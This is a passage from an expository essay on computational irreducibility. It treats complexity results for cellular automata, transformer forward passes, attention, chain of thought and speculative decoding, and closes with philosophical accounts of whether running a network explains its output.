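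Blum's speed-up theorem creates a different difficulty, because it shows that some problems have no fastest program, even ignoring constant factors. For every program that solves such a problem, there is a much faster one. A simulation of such a problem therefore can't be compared with the fastest program. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, point out that the theorem belongs to a branch of mathematics that proves programs exist without constructing them.

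Zwirn restricts his definition to functions that have a fastest program. He argues that mathematicians constructed Blum's problems specially for the proof, and that natural problems are widely thought to have a fastest program. A theorem by Leonid Levin supports this for the wide class of problems where checking a solution is faster than finding one. For automata, he shows that step-by-step simulation has a best method, since writing out n rows takes about n² operations and a two-tape machine needs no more. This does not cover programs that compute row n directly, so for those he has to assume that a fastest one exists.

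The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems require a lot of time. For example, there are functions that a two-tape Turing machine can compute in about n² log² n steps but not in n². The proof resembles Turing's. It constructs a program that reads the text of another program, runs that other program on that same text for a limited number of steps and, if it finishes, gives the opposite answer. Any program that computed the same function well within the limit would, when given its own text, have to output the opposite of its own answer.

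This problem is hard because someone designed it so that every fast program fails to solve it. The theorem gives no method for checking whether processes that weren't designed this way, such as Rule 30 or the weather, are equally hard.

Zwirn and Delahaye derive the stronger consequence that no one can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor of about log² n. This is perhaps the closest result to a proof of Wolfram's claim. A universal machine can run any program, and no general method gets the results of all programs substantially sooner than running them does. But a general method has to work for every program, including those designed to make it fail, so the theorem still allows individual programs to have shortcuts. For example, Wolfram's machine 378 takes hundreds of steps to return a number unchanged, and copying the input gives the same result immediately.

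Zenil and colleagues doubt that theorems of this kind apply to Wolfram's idea. Running time normally depends on the length of the input, but Rule 30 started from one black cell is a single computation with a fixed start. Zwirn and Delahaye address this by treating the row number as the input, so their definition concerns all rows together. They note that for any single row, the fastest program is always one that stores the answer and prints it.

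### Simulations that have to copy the original

*Free Agency and Determinism* (Krumm and Müller, 2023) defines computational sourcehood, which keeps Zwirn's condition about the route but drops the one about speed. A process has computational sourcehood if a program can typically reproduce its outputs only by running an almost exact step-by-step simulation of it, however long that takes.

Krumm and Müller are interested in free will, and their example is a cook named John, who chooses his breakfast from thousands of dishes. One evening, researchers scan John and his flat perfectly, put the data and a computer in a safe, and let the computer work out what he will cook. Krumm and Müller argue that what matters is whether the computer had to reproduce the thoughts and feelings behind John's choice, not whether it finishes before or after breakfast. If every successful prediction requires reproducing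 them, they consider John the source of his decision, because the computer has only made another copy of him.

Krumm and Müller conjecture that sourcehood is common. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (2021), a preprint of the same work, states the conjecture as the claim that every universal Turing machine reproduces the outputs of most other Turing machines by some form of step-by-step simulation. The universal machines in standard textbooks work this way. But "some form of" simulation is hard to define exactly, and the exceptions may differ from one universal machine to the next. Krumm and Müller try several formal definitions and leave the question partly open.

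The two-input network b + ReLU(a − b) would have to be an exception, because the second network that returns the larger number produces all the same outputs by different steps. The conjecture allows such exceptions but includes no test for identifying them.

### Rule 110 and parallel computers

The counts so far include every operation, even those that could run at the same time. Sequential depth is the number of steps that must run one after another, however many processors are available. Adding 64 numbers takes 63 additions, but 32 processors can finish in six rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on.

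Rule 90 has a low sequential depth for every starting row. The colour of a cell after 1,000 steps depends on 64 cells of the starting row, those whose binomial coefficients are odd by Lucas' test. The cell is black if an odd number of those 64 are black, so six rounds of comparing pairs can replace 1,000 successive updates.

Rule 110 seems to be different. Under this rule, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black, and all other cells keep their colour (Cook 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*).

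Cook's proof that this rule is universal uses an intermediate device, the cyclic tag system, which consists of a string of digits and a list of words. At each step, the system deletes the first digit of the string and, if that digit was 1, adds the current word to the end. Either way, it moves on to the next word in the list, returning to the first after the last. With the words 01 and 1, for instance, the string 110 becomes 1001, then 0011, then 011.

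As *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains, Cook showed that some cyclic tag system can simulate a universal Turing machine, and that Rule 110 can simulate a large class of cyclic tag systems, including that one. Gliders represent the digits, and collisions between gliders delete and add digits. The starting row needs a designed middle section, with patterns that repeat forever on both sides. The proof therefore does not cover the pattern that grows from one black cell.

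The consequences for parallel computers involve two classes of problems, P and NC. P contains the problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, which means in at most about some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NC contains those that a polynomial number of processors can solve in a time that grows only like a power of log n. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P translates easily into it. If one P-complete problem were in NC, every problem in P would be too. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P are not in NC, but nobody has proved it.

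Predicting a cell after t steps is in P, since running the automaton takes about t² updates. *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) proved that for Rule 110 the problem is also P-complete. The proof relies on using Rule 110 to simulate Turing machines. Researchers had assumed that this takes exponentially many steps, which would be too slow for the proof, but Neary and Woods reduced the number to a polynomial. If P ≠ NC, as is commonly believed, no parallel computer of reasonable size can predict Rule 110 in a time that grows like a power of log t.

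*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) makes the stronger claim that because Rule 110 is universal, finding a cell in row N requires simulating every step in sequence, "without shortcuts". This does not follow. The argument relies on an unproved conjecture, and even if true, the conjecture would not rule out smaller savings. A method with a sequential depth of √N would reduce a million successive steps to a thousand without putting the problem in NC.

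Some P-complete automata do allow savings on this scale. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) constructs automata that are deliberately slow, for example taking n² steps to simulate n steps of a Turing machine. Predicting them is still P-complete, but anyone who knows which machine the starting row encodes can run that machine for a thousand steps instead of running the automaton for a million. P-completeness also concerns the hardest starting rows, so others, such as the all-white row in Rule 110, can be easy to predict.

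Life Without Death is a two-dimensional automaton in which a cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, and never turns off again. Griffeath and Moore's *Life Without Death is P-complete* shows that growing lines of cells, called ladders, can turn or block each other in ways that reproduce any logic circuit. Predicting the automaton for a finite time is therefore P-complete. The same construction shows that its behaviour over unlimited time is undecidable when the starting pattern has a repeating background.

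### Short programs and long runs

Chaitin (2005), in *Algorithmic Irreducibility in a Cellular Automata Universe*, distinguishes Wolfram's irreducibility, which concerns time, from irreducible information. A string of digits is irreducible information if no program that computes it is substantially shorter than the string.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A very short program can print 01 repeated a thousand times, even though that string has 2,000 digits. The choice of programming language hardly matters for long strings, because a translator from one language to another adds only a fixed length to the program.

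Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, as counting shows. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. Showing that a given string is incompressible is much harder, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string.

Chaitin's standard example of irreducible information is the number Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program stops on a particular universal machine. Nobody can determine N binary digits of Ω with a theory of much fewer than N bits. Yet Chaitin describes a cellular automaton that would compute better and better approximations to Ω. Each digit would eventually settle on its correct value, but there is no general way to tell when it has.

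The first billion cells in the centre column of Rule 30 look random, but their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. The rule takes eight bits to specify, and a short program that applies it can print all the cells. The only known difficulty is the time the program takes to run.

Kolmogorov complexity is therefore a bad test for Wolfram's kind of irreducibility, as Zwirn and Delahaye found when they tried to use it. They considered an automaton that adds a black cell to each end of the row at every step. The complexity of row n grows about as much as that of the number n, but row n is easy to predict without running the automaton.

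They also tried Charles Bennett's measure, logical depth. Roughly, the logical depth of a string is the time its shortest program takes to produce it. A string of a million zeros has little depth for its length, because a short program prints it quickly. A random string also has little depth, because its shortest program contains the whole string and only has to print it. A string is deep if its shortest program is short but takes a long time to run. The first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column would be an example if no equally short program produced them faster.

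This is closer to Wolfram's idea but is still different. If a process only outputs 0 or 1, neither answer can be deep, however much work it takes to find the correct one. The shortest program for one row may also differ from the shortest program for the next, whereas irreducibility is about whether a single program can find every row quickly.

Unlike Rule 30, a lookup table is fast but huge. It lists the answer for every input in some range, so a program only has to find the right entry. A table of the first billion cells in Rule 30's centre column takes up a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, and a program can read any of those cells almost instantly. But somebody had to run the automaton to fill the table, and the table doesn't help to find the next cell after the first billion.

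### HashLife

A program can also build a lookup table as it runs and use it to speed up the rest of the run. *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (Gosper, 1984) describes such an algorithm, now known as HashLife, using the Game of Life as an example.

HashLife divides the grid into square blocks, each made of four smaller blocks, and stores identical blocks only once. In the Game of Life, no influence travels faster than one cell per step, so a block of 8 × 8 cells determines what its central 4 × 4 cells will look like two steps later, whatever surrounds it. A block of 1,024 × 1,024 cells determines its central 512 × 512 cells 256 steps later. The program works out each result once, by combining results for smaller blocks. When the same block turns up again, anywhere on the grid and at any time, the program looks up the stored result. The final pattern is exact.

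An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's describes using HashLife to run some Game of Life patterns for trillions of generations, and reports that people have even used it on large patterns that simulate Turing machines. The Game of Life is universal, so a system can be universal and still have many patterns that a program can run far faster than cell by cell.

HashLife's speed depends on repetition. If a pattern is so disordered that the same blocks rarely recur, the program has little to look up and still has to maintain its table. Its enormous speed-ups on repetitive patterns therefore don't contradict the theorem that universal machines have no general speed-up.

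### Two meanings of "shorter"

Rule 30 has a tiny description and a long run, while a large neural network has an enormous description and a comparatively short run:

| | Description | Work for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 30, centre cell of row 1,000 | Eight bits for the rule, plus a short program | About a million cell updates |
| Table of Rule 30's first billion centre cells | A billion bits | One look-up |
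| Language model with 175 billion weights | 175 billion numbers, plus a short program | About one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token |

Rule 30's description is already so short that a shortcut for it has to be faster. For a network, a "shorter" account could mean fewer numbers or fewer operations, and an account with fewer numbers can take more operations. For example, if a formula could generate half the weights, the network's description would shrink by almost half, because those weights would not need to be stored. But a program that recomputed them from the formula for every token would be slower than the original.

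## Whether a trained network's computation has shortcuts

A program can run a trained network once, run it repeatedly to generate text, or change its weights in training. These computations differ in how much work they take and how much of it must happen in sequence, so some may have shortcuts and others may not.

### The depth and the work of a forward pass

A transformer with 32 layers uses all 32 whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a longer prompt only adds work within each layer. In Rule 30, by contrast, each additional row adds another step.

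Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this precise with threshold circuits. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 if the count reaches a set number. The class TC0 contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits of these gates can solve with a depth that doesn't grow with input size. It lies inside NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve quickly.

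Merrill and Sabharwal assume that for an input of n tokens, every number inside the transformer has at most a fixed multiple of log n bits. That is enough to store the position of a token but not the whole text. A calculation that involves only a few such numbers has a polynomial number of possible inputs, so a circuit of depth 3 can list every case and pick out the right one. The only calculations that involve all n tokens are sums, and threshold gates can add n short numbers in constant depth. Each layer therefore adds a fixed amount to the circuit's depth. For 32 layers, the total depth is 291 plus 64 times the depth of one addition, however long the text is.

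This limits what a single forward pass can compute. TC0 lies inside L, the class of problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to log n. Most computer scientists believe that L does not contain all of P. If so, no transformer of this kind can, in one pass, solve every system of linear equations or predict Rule 110 for every starting row and number of steps, because both problems are P-complete.

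Merrill and Sabharwal point out that such limits apply to exact answers and to sufficiently long inputs, so a large network may handle all the short cases. More precise arithmetic does not seem to help. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) places transformers in the same class even with far more precision than is practical. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers that answer immediately tend to put them in that class.

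A single forward pass is therefore too shallow to resemble the long runs in Wolfram's examples, but it can still require many operations. The usual rule of thumb is one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so a network with 7 billion weights performs about 14 billion operations per token, or 7 trillion for a text of 500 tokens.

These figures describe the standard method, and a particular network might allow one with fewer multiplications. Suppose one layer multiplies 4,096 numbers by a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, which takes about 16.8 million multiplications. If that table is the product of a 4,096 × 100 table and a 100 × 4,096 table, the program can multiply by the two smaller tables in turn and get the same result with 819,200 multiplications, about a twentieth as many. No one can tell from the number of weights alone whether a network has this structure.

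### Lower bounds for attention

The rule of thumb leaves out attention, the part of a transformer that lets tokens influence one another. An attention head computes three short lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. To score a pair of tokens, it multiplies one token's query by the other's key, entry by entry, adds up the products, scales the sum and takes its exponential. The head then outputs, for each token, an average of all the values, weighted by the scores.

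With n tokens there are about n² attention scores, or ten billion for a text of 100,000 tokens. A language model has about half as many because each token is compared only with earlier ones. In a network with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, processing a token takes about 524,000 attention operations for each earlier token, so attention exceeds the 14 billion operations for the weights when the text reaches about 27,000 tokens.

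The queries, keys and values contain far fewer than n² numbers, so an algorithm might get the averages without computing every score. Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, study this for lists whose length grows like log n, allowing a very small error. They show that if the numbers in the lists grow more slowly than √log n, an algorithm can compute the averages in time almost proportional to n. It replaces the exponential with a polynomial, which turns the n × n table of scores into the product of two thin tables that are quick to multiply.

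If the numbers are as large as a certain multiple of √log n, no such algorithm exists, provided that the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is true. SETH is about the problem of deciding whether a formula made of true-or-false variables can be made true by some assignment of those variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2^m attempts for a formula with m variables. SETH states that no algorithm is substantially better, say 1.99^m, once the clauses of the formula can be long enough. It is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved either.

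Alman and Song show how to use attention to find the closest pair between two sets of n vectors of zeros and ones. If SETH is true, even finding an approximately closest pair takes nearly n² steps. They use one set as queries and the other as keys, so that the closest vectors get the highest scores. Dividing by the total score could hide those high scores, so they also modify the vectors to keep the totals roughly equal. An algorithm that computed attention in n^1.99 steps could therefore be used to find the closest pair about as fast, which would contradict SETH.

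This result only rules out fast algorithms that are almost exact. In *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*, Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) rule out most of the less accurate ones too. If all values lie between 0 and 1, a program that always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. They prove, again assuming SETH, that no algorithm substantially faster than n² can guarantee an error below 0.5 on every input. Even if a program first spends polynomial time processing the stored keys and values, it cannot guarantee a useful approximation for each new token in much less than n steps.

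Solving many problems together sometimes takes fewer operations than solving them one by one. For example, evaluating a polynomial of degree n at n points separately takes about n² operations, but a joint method needs only slightly more than n. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that computing a transformer's many attention heads together offers no comparable reduction if the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is true and each token is represented by a short list of numbers. Any algorithm then needs about L × H × n² steps to compute a transformer with L layers and H heads per layer on n tokens.

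These results come closest to proving that part of a forward pass has no shortcut, but a particular network could still have one. Saha and colleagues write part of a hard search problem into the weights, so their theorem rules out only an algorithm that is fast for every transformer. A trained transformer whose heads mostly look at the previous token would be easy to speed up. All the theorems also concern the worst-case input. Haverbeck and colleagues note that existing approximations can work well on typical texts, and conclude that fast methods have to exploit some structure in the data. HashLife similarly exploits repetition in Game of Life patterns.

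The bounds also describe what happens as the text, the lists and the numbers in them all grow together, whereas a finished network has lists of a fixed length. If their entries also stay below a fixed limit, Alman and Song's fast algorithm would work once the text was long enough. That is little help in practice, because √log n is still below 4 for a million tokens. In *Support Basis*, Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues report that real models rarely satisfy the condition on small entries, and they propose another fast method that doesn't require it.

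### Generation and chain of thought

To generate 500 tokens, a model with 32 layers runs 500 passes in sequence, for a total of 16,000 layers. The depth grows with the length of the text, so the proof that transformers stay in TC0 no longer applies. Models can use this extra depth to work on a problem by writing out intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain of thought.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how much these steps add. The answer depends on how their number grows with the length n of the input:

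| Intermediate tokens | Problems that transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | At least everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do while reading the input once |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The main step in the proof is to construct a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, producing one token for each of the machine's steps. The tokens record what the machine did, so the network can read a tape cell by finding the record of the machine's last visit to it. The construction needs slightly non-standard attention and scaling between layers, and numerical precision that grows with the length of the text. It shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In the other direction, a Turing machine can simulate t steps of a transformer in roughly t² + n² steps.

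Such transformers can carry out any computation if there is no limit on the number of tokens. The halting problem therefore applies to them, so no program can determine, for every idealised transformer and every prompt, whether the text will ever end. As with Rule 110, some runs are still easy to predict. If a model starts repeating the same sentence and its choice of tokens depends only on the last few hundred, anyone can work out what the millionth token will be.

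Some long chains of thought cannot be made much shorter. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove that for any ε > 0 and any reasonable number of steps r(n) ≥ n, transformers can solve some problems in about r(n)^(1+ε) steps that no transformer can solve in about r(n). For example, some problems that transformers can solve in about n^1.01 steps cannot be solved in about n.

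The proof of the time hierarchy theorem relies on one program that reads and runs any other. Le and colleagues couldn't copy it because it is unclear what it would mean for a transformer to read and run another transformer, so they use Turing machines instead. Turing machines with about t³ steps can solve any problem that transformers can solve with t steps. Turing machines with t⁹ steps can solve more, and transformers with t⁹ steps can imitate them. Transformers can therefore solve more problems with t⁹ steps than with t. To narrow the gap, they add meaningless symbols to the end of the input. If t and t^(1+ε) steps let transformers solve the same problems, the longer inputs would make t^(1+ε) and t^(1+2ε) steps equivalent as well, and so on up to t⁹, which would contradict the first result.

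The theorem concerns the best possible transformer for a problem, so it does not show that a particular model writes the shortest possible chain. Models may well write many tokens that contribute nothing to the answer.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* goes further and claims that many important problems need long sequences of steps. It calls a problem inherently serial if it can't be solved by a class of circuits equivalent to NC, and it uses sudoku as an illustration. Many squares in an easy puzzle can be filled in independently, so more solvers would finish sooner, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so extra solvers have to wait. The hypothesis is that predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many bodies, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial. If so, making a network wider cannot replace additional steps.

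Some automata are P-complete, so for them the hypothesis follows from the common belief that P is larger than NC. It is more of an extrapolation for mathematical questions in general. The paper warns that its arguments concern the worst case, that a parallel method may cover most instances people meet in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

The paper also contains a theorem about diffusion models, a type of network often used to generate images. A diffusion model starts from noise and refines it in up to thousands of successive steps. The theorem shows that if the network doing the refining is in TC0, the whole procedure can only solve problems in TC0, even with infinitely many steps. A long sequence of passes through a network can therefore have a shallow equivalent. Nobody has a practical method for using this result to run diffusion models in parallel, but according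 to the paper, one might exist.

### Speculative decoding

Engineers can already reduce the number of sequential passes without changing the model's output. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, let a small model guess what the large one will write. They proceed as follows:

1. The small model writes a draft of a few tokens, say five, one after another.
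2. The large model processes the text with the draft in a single pass. Because it handles all positions side by side, this gives its own probabilities for each of the five tokens and for a sixth.
3. The program checks the draft from left to right. If the large model considers a token at least as probable as the small model does, the program keeps it. If the large model gives it probability p and the small one a higher probability q, the program keeps it with probability p/q.
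4. At the first token it rejects, the program discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement. It draws only from tokens that the large model considers more probable than the small one does, in proportion to the difference.
5. If it keeps all five tokens, it draws the sixth from the large model's probabilities.

The procedure gives each token exactly the probability that the large model gives it. Suppose the only possible words are "yes" and "no". The small model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the large model gives them 60% and 40%. The small model proposes "yes" 80% of the time, and the program keeps three quarters of those proposals, so it outputs "yes" 60% of the time. It keeps every proposed "no", which accounts for another 20%. In the remaining 20% of cases, it rejects "yes" and replaces it with "no", bringing the total for "no" to 40%.

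In this example, the program keeps 80% of the drafted tokens. If that rate holds throughout and the small model costs nothing, a draft of five yields an average of 3.69 tokens per pass of the large model. Leviathan and colleagues calculate the effect on speed and on total work, both compared with ordinary generation:

| Share of drafted tokens kept | Length of draft | Speed | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
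| 60% | 2 | 1.96 times | 1.53 times |
| 80% | 2 | 2.44 times | 1.23 times |
| 80% | 5 | 3.69 times | 1.63 times |
| 90% | 2 | 2.71 times | 1.11 times |
| 90% | 10 | 6.86 times | 1.60 times |

The method requires fewer sequential passes but more operations, because the large model also processes tokens that the program then discards. It still saves time because chips often spend longer fetching the weights from memory than calculating with them, and checking six positions requires fetching the weights only once.

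In tests with a language model of 11 billion weights, speculative decoding made generation two to three times as fast. *DiFR* (2025) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) give the same range. In the table, drafts of two tokens reach about that speed when the program keeps 60% to 90% of the drafted tokens, but this share depends on the text and on how similar the two models are. Leviathan and colleagues also drafted German translations with just a lookup table that guesses each word from the one before it. The program kept about 20% of the guesses, which made generation 25% faster.

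Speculative decoding is not a shortcut in Wolfram's sense, because the number of passes through the large model still grows in proportion to the length of the text. With an acceptance rate of 80%, generation could be at most five times as fast, even if drafts were unlimited and took no time. The method does show that a model about a hundred times smaller can often predict the large model's next token. But to guarantee the right probabilities, the large model still has to check every token, including those the small model got right. Leviathan and colleagues note that skipping these checks would save much more time, but this would require another way of knowing which guesses are good.

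### Networks that replace long processes

A network can itself be a shortcut for another process. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies finite automata. A finite automaton, unlike a cellular automaton, is a single machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. It reads a sequence of symbols one at a time, and each symbol, together with the current state, determines the next state. The obvious way to find the state after T symbols takes T successive steps.

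The simplest interesting example is computing the parity of T bits, which is whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s. The machine has two states, 0 for even and 1 for odd. It starts in state 0, switches state when it reads a 1, and stays in the same state when it reads a 0. For the bits 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1, it goes through the states 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, so the answer is odd.

One way to save steps is to combine symbols before knowing the state. Each 1 means "switch" and each 0 means "stay". Two switches in a row amount to a stay, and a switch and a stay amount to a switch. The eight symbols above therefore form four pairs: switch, stay, switch, switch. Combining these in pairs gives switch and stay, and combining those gives switch. This takes three rounds instead of eight steps, and a million symbols would take 20 rounds. The method works for every finite automaton because each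 symbol is a rule that turns old states into new ones, and any two such rules can be combined into one. Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can do this with a number of layers that grows like log T.

For parity, a single transformer layer is enough. Attention can give all the bits equal weight, which yields their average, here 5/8. Multiplying by the number of bits gives the count, s = 5. A row of ReLU units can then turn the count into its parity:

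parity = s − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − 2 ReLU(s − 3) + 2 ReLU(s − 4) − …

For s = 5 this is 5 − 8 + 6 − 4 + 2 = 1. Each term reverses the line's slope, so the result zigzags between 0 and 1 as the count rises. The formula needs about one unit for every possible count up to T.

Liu and colleagues call a network a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the input length T. A shortcut takes fewer sequential steps but may not reduce the total computation. For example, the two-state machine computes the parity after every symbol in T steps, while a transformer layer that does the same has to average over all the preceding bits at each position, which takes about T²/2 additions.

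A fixed number of layers also suffices for many other finite automata. Liu and colleagues show this with a theorem from algebra that breaks these automata down into counters and simple memory units. The smallest exception has 60 states and tracks certain rearrangements of five objects. A fixed number of layers is not enough for the exceptions unless TC0 equals a larger class of circuits, which most experts doubt.

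These theorems don't give Rule 110 or Rule 30 a shortcut, because the sizes of their networks grow with the number of states, and a row of 100 cells has 2^100 possible states. In a pattern that keeps spreading, the number of states has no limit. The theorems apply to long processes with a small memory, which always have a shallow equivalent.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether training finds such solutions. They trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. Training used at most a million of the at least 2^100 possible sequences, so the networks could not have memorised the answers. For every automaton, the best of 20 networks was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind.

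On parity, accuracy fell when the proportion of 1s differed from the training data, and fell sharply on longer sequences. The formula above may show why. If it stops after the third ReLU, it is correct for counts up to 4 but gives −1 for a count of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that their networks also count first and then look up the parity, and so fail on counts that were rare in training. The errors fit this account, but the researchers did not fully work out the mechanism and interpreted only a few simple models.

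Transformers trained to write down the states one after another and to give more weight to recent tokens answered correctly on the unusual and the longer sequences too. In this case the shortcut was faster than the step-by-step method but less reliable. The step-by-step method has to handle only two states and two symbols, all of which appear early in training.

### Predicting the result of training

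Training changes the weights in a long sequence of small updates, each of which depends on the current weights. A shortcut would give the final weights, or at least the trained network's behaviour, without performing the updates. Such shortcuts exist for some simplified networks.

A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear function, such as ReLU, between them. It can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so a single layer could compute the same function. Its training is still complicated, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013) gives formulas for how such networks change during training.

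The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and turns an input x into b × a × x. Suppose the correct output is s times x, and both weights start at the same small value. Training then has to bring the product u = ab to s. If the updates are very small, u grows at the rate 2u(s − u), and its value at time t is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) e^(−2st)),

where u₀ is the starting value, e is about 2.718 and t is the number of updates times their step size. With s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, u is still only 0.007 at t = 1. It reaches 0.5 at about t = 3.45 and 0.994 at t = 6. With a step size of 0.001, t = 6 means 6,000 updates, but evaluating the formula takes a handful of operations.

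The example reproduces the long plateau followed by rapid improvement that researchers often see in real training. If s is 2, the product reaches half its target at t = 1.9, so the network learns stronger relationships sooner. Larger linear networks also learn stronger relationships first. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), they learn the separate patterns that link inputs to outputs in the training data one by one.

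Another solvable case is a network with extremely wide layers. Each weight has to move only slightly during training, so the output depends almost linearly on the changes in the weights. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) names the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, as a theory of this type. In the limit of infinite width, the trained network's answer to a new input is a weighted combination of the answers in the training data, with coefficients that come from a system of linear equations. Solving these equations replaces the training run, but it can still take a lot of computation. With a million training examples, the standard method takes on the order of a million cubed, or 10^18, operations.

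Neither theory can predict the weights of a current language model. Linear networks lack the nonlinear functions that let real networks do more than add up their inputs. In the infinitely wide limit, training hardly changes what the hidden units respond to, whereas much of the benefit of training ordinary networks comes from such changes. Researchers have extended the linear results somewhat. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (2022) reports that its formulas are also relevant to nonlinear networks, and *Make Haste Slowly* analyses certain ReLU networks by treating them as combinations of linear modules. But the 2023 review describes an exact solution for networks of any depth, trained on any data, as a "gold standard" that has yet to be reached.

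Developers have to run the training to get the weights, although scaling laws let them estimate a large model's average error in advance. Even for small networks, the task and the design don't determine how training turns out. When Liu and colleagues trained ten transformers on parity with different random choices, the models' progress varied widely. In some of the team's experiments, accuracy fell again as training went on.

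## Whether running a system explains what it does

If there is no shortcut for computing a network's output, people have to run the network to get it. Whether the run also explains the output depends on what counts as an explanation, which philosophers of science disagree about. By some of their standards, every forward pass explains its own output, but by others even a record of a million passes could fail to explain any of them.

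### Deriving an output from the weights

When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops slightly before it rises. Hempel and Oppenheim explain why in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury. The mercury then heats up and expands much more than the glass does. This explanation combines facts about the case, such as the hot water and the partly filled glass tube, with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, they logically imply that the mercury will first drop and then rise.

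Hempel and Oppenheim took this as the pattern for scientific explanation in general. Philosophers call it the deductive-nomological model, where "nomological" roughly means "lawful". It sets four conditions:

- The description of the event follows logically from the explanation.
- The derivation needs at least one general law.
- Experiments or observations could, at least in principle, test the explanation.
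- Everything in the explanation is true.

According to Hempel and Oppenheim, explanations and predictions have the same logical form, but an explanation derives an event after it has happened and a prediction derives it beforehand. On this view, a burst tyre doesn't fully explain why a car overturned, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

A forward pass seems to meet all four conditions. The input and the weights are the facts of the case, and the rules by which units turn their inputs into outputs are general. The output follows strictly from them, and anyone can check it on another machine. The claim that a particular chip follows these rules is empirical, even if rules of arithmetic are not laws of nature, and chips that round differently can produce different texts.

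Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, argues more generally that every run of a computer model is a strict deduction. He works with agent-based models, in which simulated people or households follow simple rules and interact with their neighbours. Each step of such a program has the form "if the state is x, the next state is y", so a run is a chain of logical inferences and every state it reaches is a theorem. This is true even of models that use random numbers, because a computer calculates these by a fixed formula from a starting number called the seed. It is also true of a language model that draws its tokens with such a formula, as long as the record of the run includes the seed.

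On Hempel and Oppenheim's account, a run explains a single output, but a regularity is harder to explain. Hempel and Oppenheim explain Galileo's law of falling bodies by deriving it from Newton's more general laws and the mass and radius of the earth. Any number of measured falls would only be further instances of Galileo's law. Similarly, a thousand correct outputs are instances of a network's reliability. Unless there are few enough possible inputs to try them all, deriving that reliability requires something more general than runs.

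### Flagpoles, birth control pills and irrelevant detail

A flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Anyone who knows that light travels in straight lines can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height and the sun's angle, or the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* uses this example against the deductive-nomological model. Both derivations meet the model's conditions, but only the first is an explanation, because the pole causes the shadow and the shadow doesn't affect the pole's height.

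Derivations can also run backwards through a network, from output to input. The two-input network computes b + ReLU(a − b). If b is 2 and the output is 7, then ReLU(a − 2) must be 5, so a must be 7. This derivation is as strict as a forward pass, but the output doesn't explain the input.

A forward pass computes each value from the values that cause it, so the flagpole example doesn't show that running a network fails to explain what it does. The example does undermine the argument that a run explains because it is a strict derivation, since deriving the flagpole's height from its shadow is equally strict but doesn't explain the height.

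Another well-known counterexample, from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, is more damaging. No man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant. John Jones is a man who takes them regularly, so he does not get pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills have nothing to do with why he doesn't get pregnant. Salmon concluded that an explanation, unlike an argument, fails if it includes irrelevant premises.

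A run of a large network, treated as an explanation of its output, may include many irrelevant premises. A network with 7 billion weights multiplies by all of them for each token, including any that make no difference to the result. If the output depended on only a few hundred units, a complete record of the run would not identify them.

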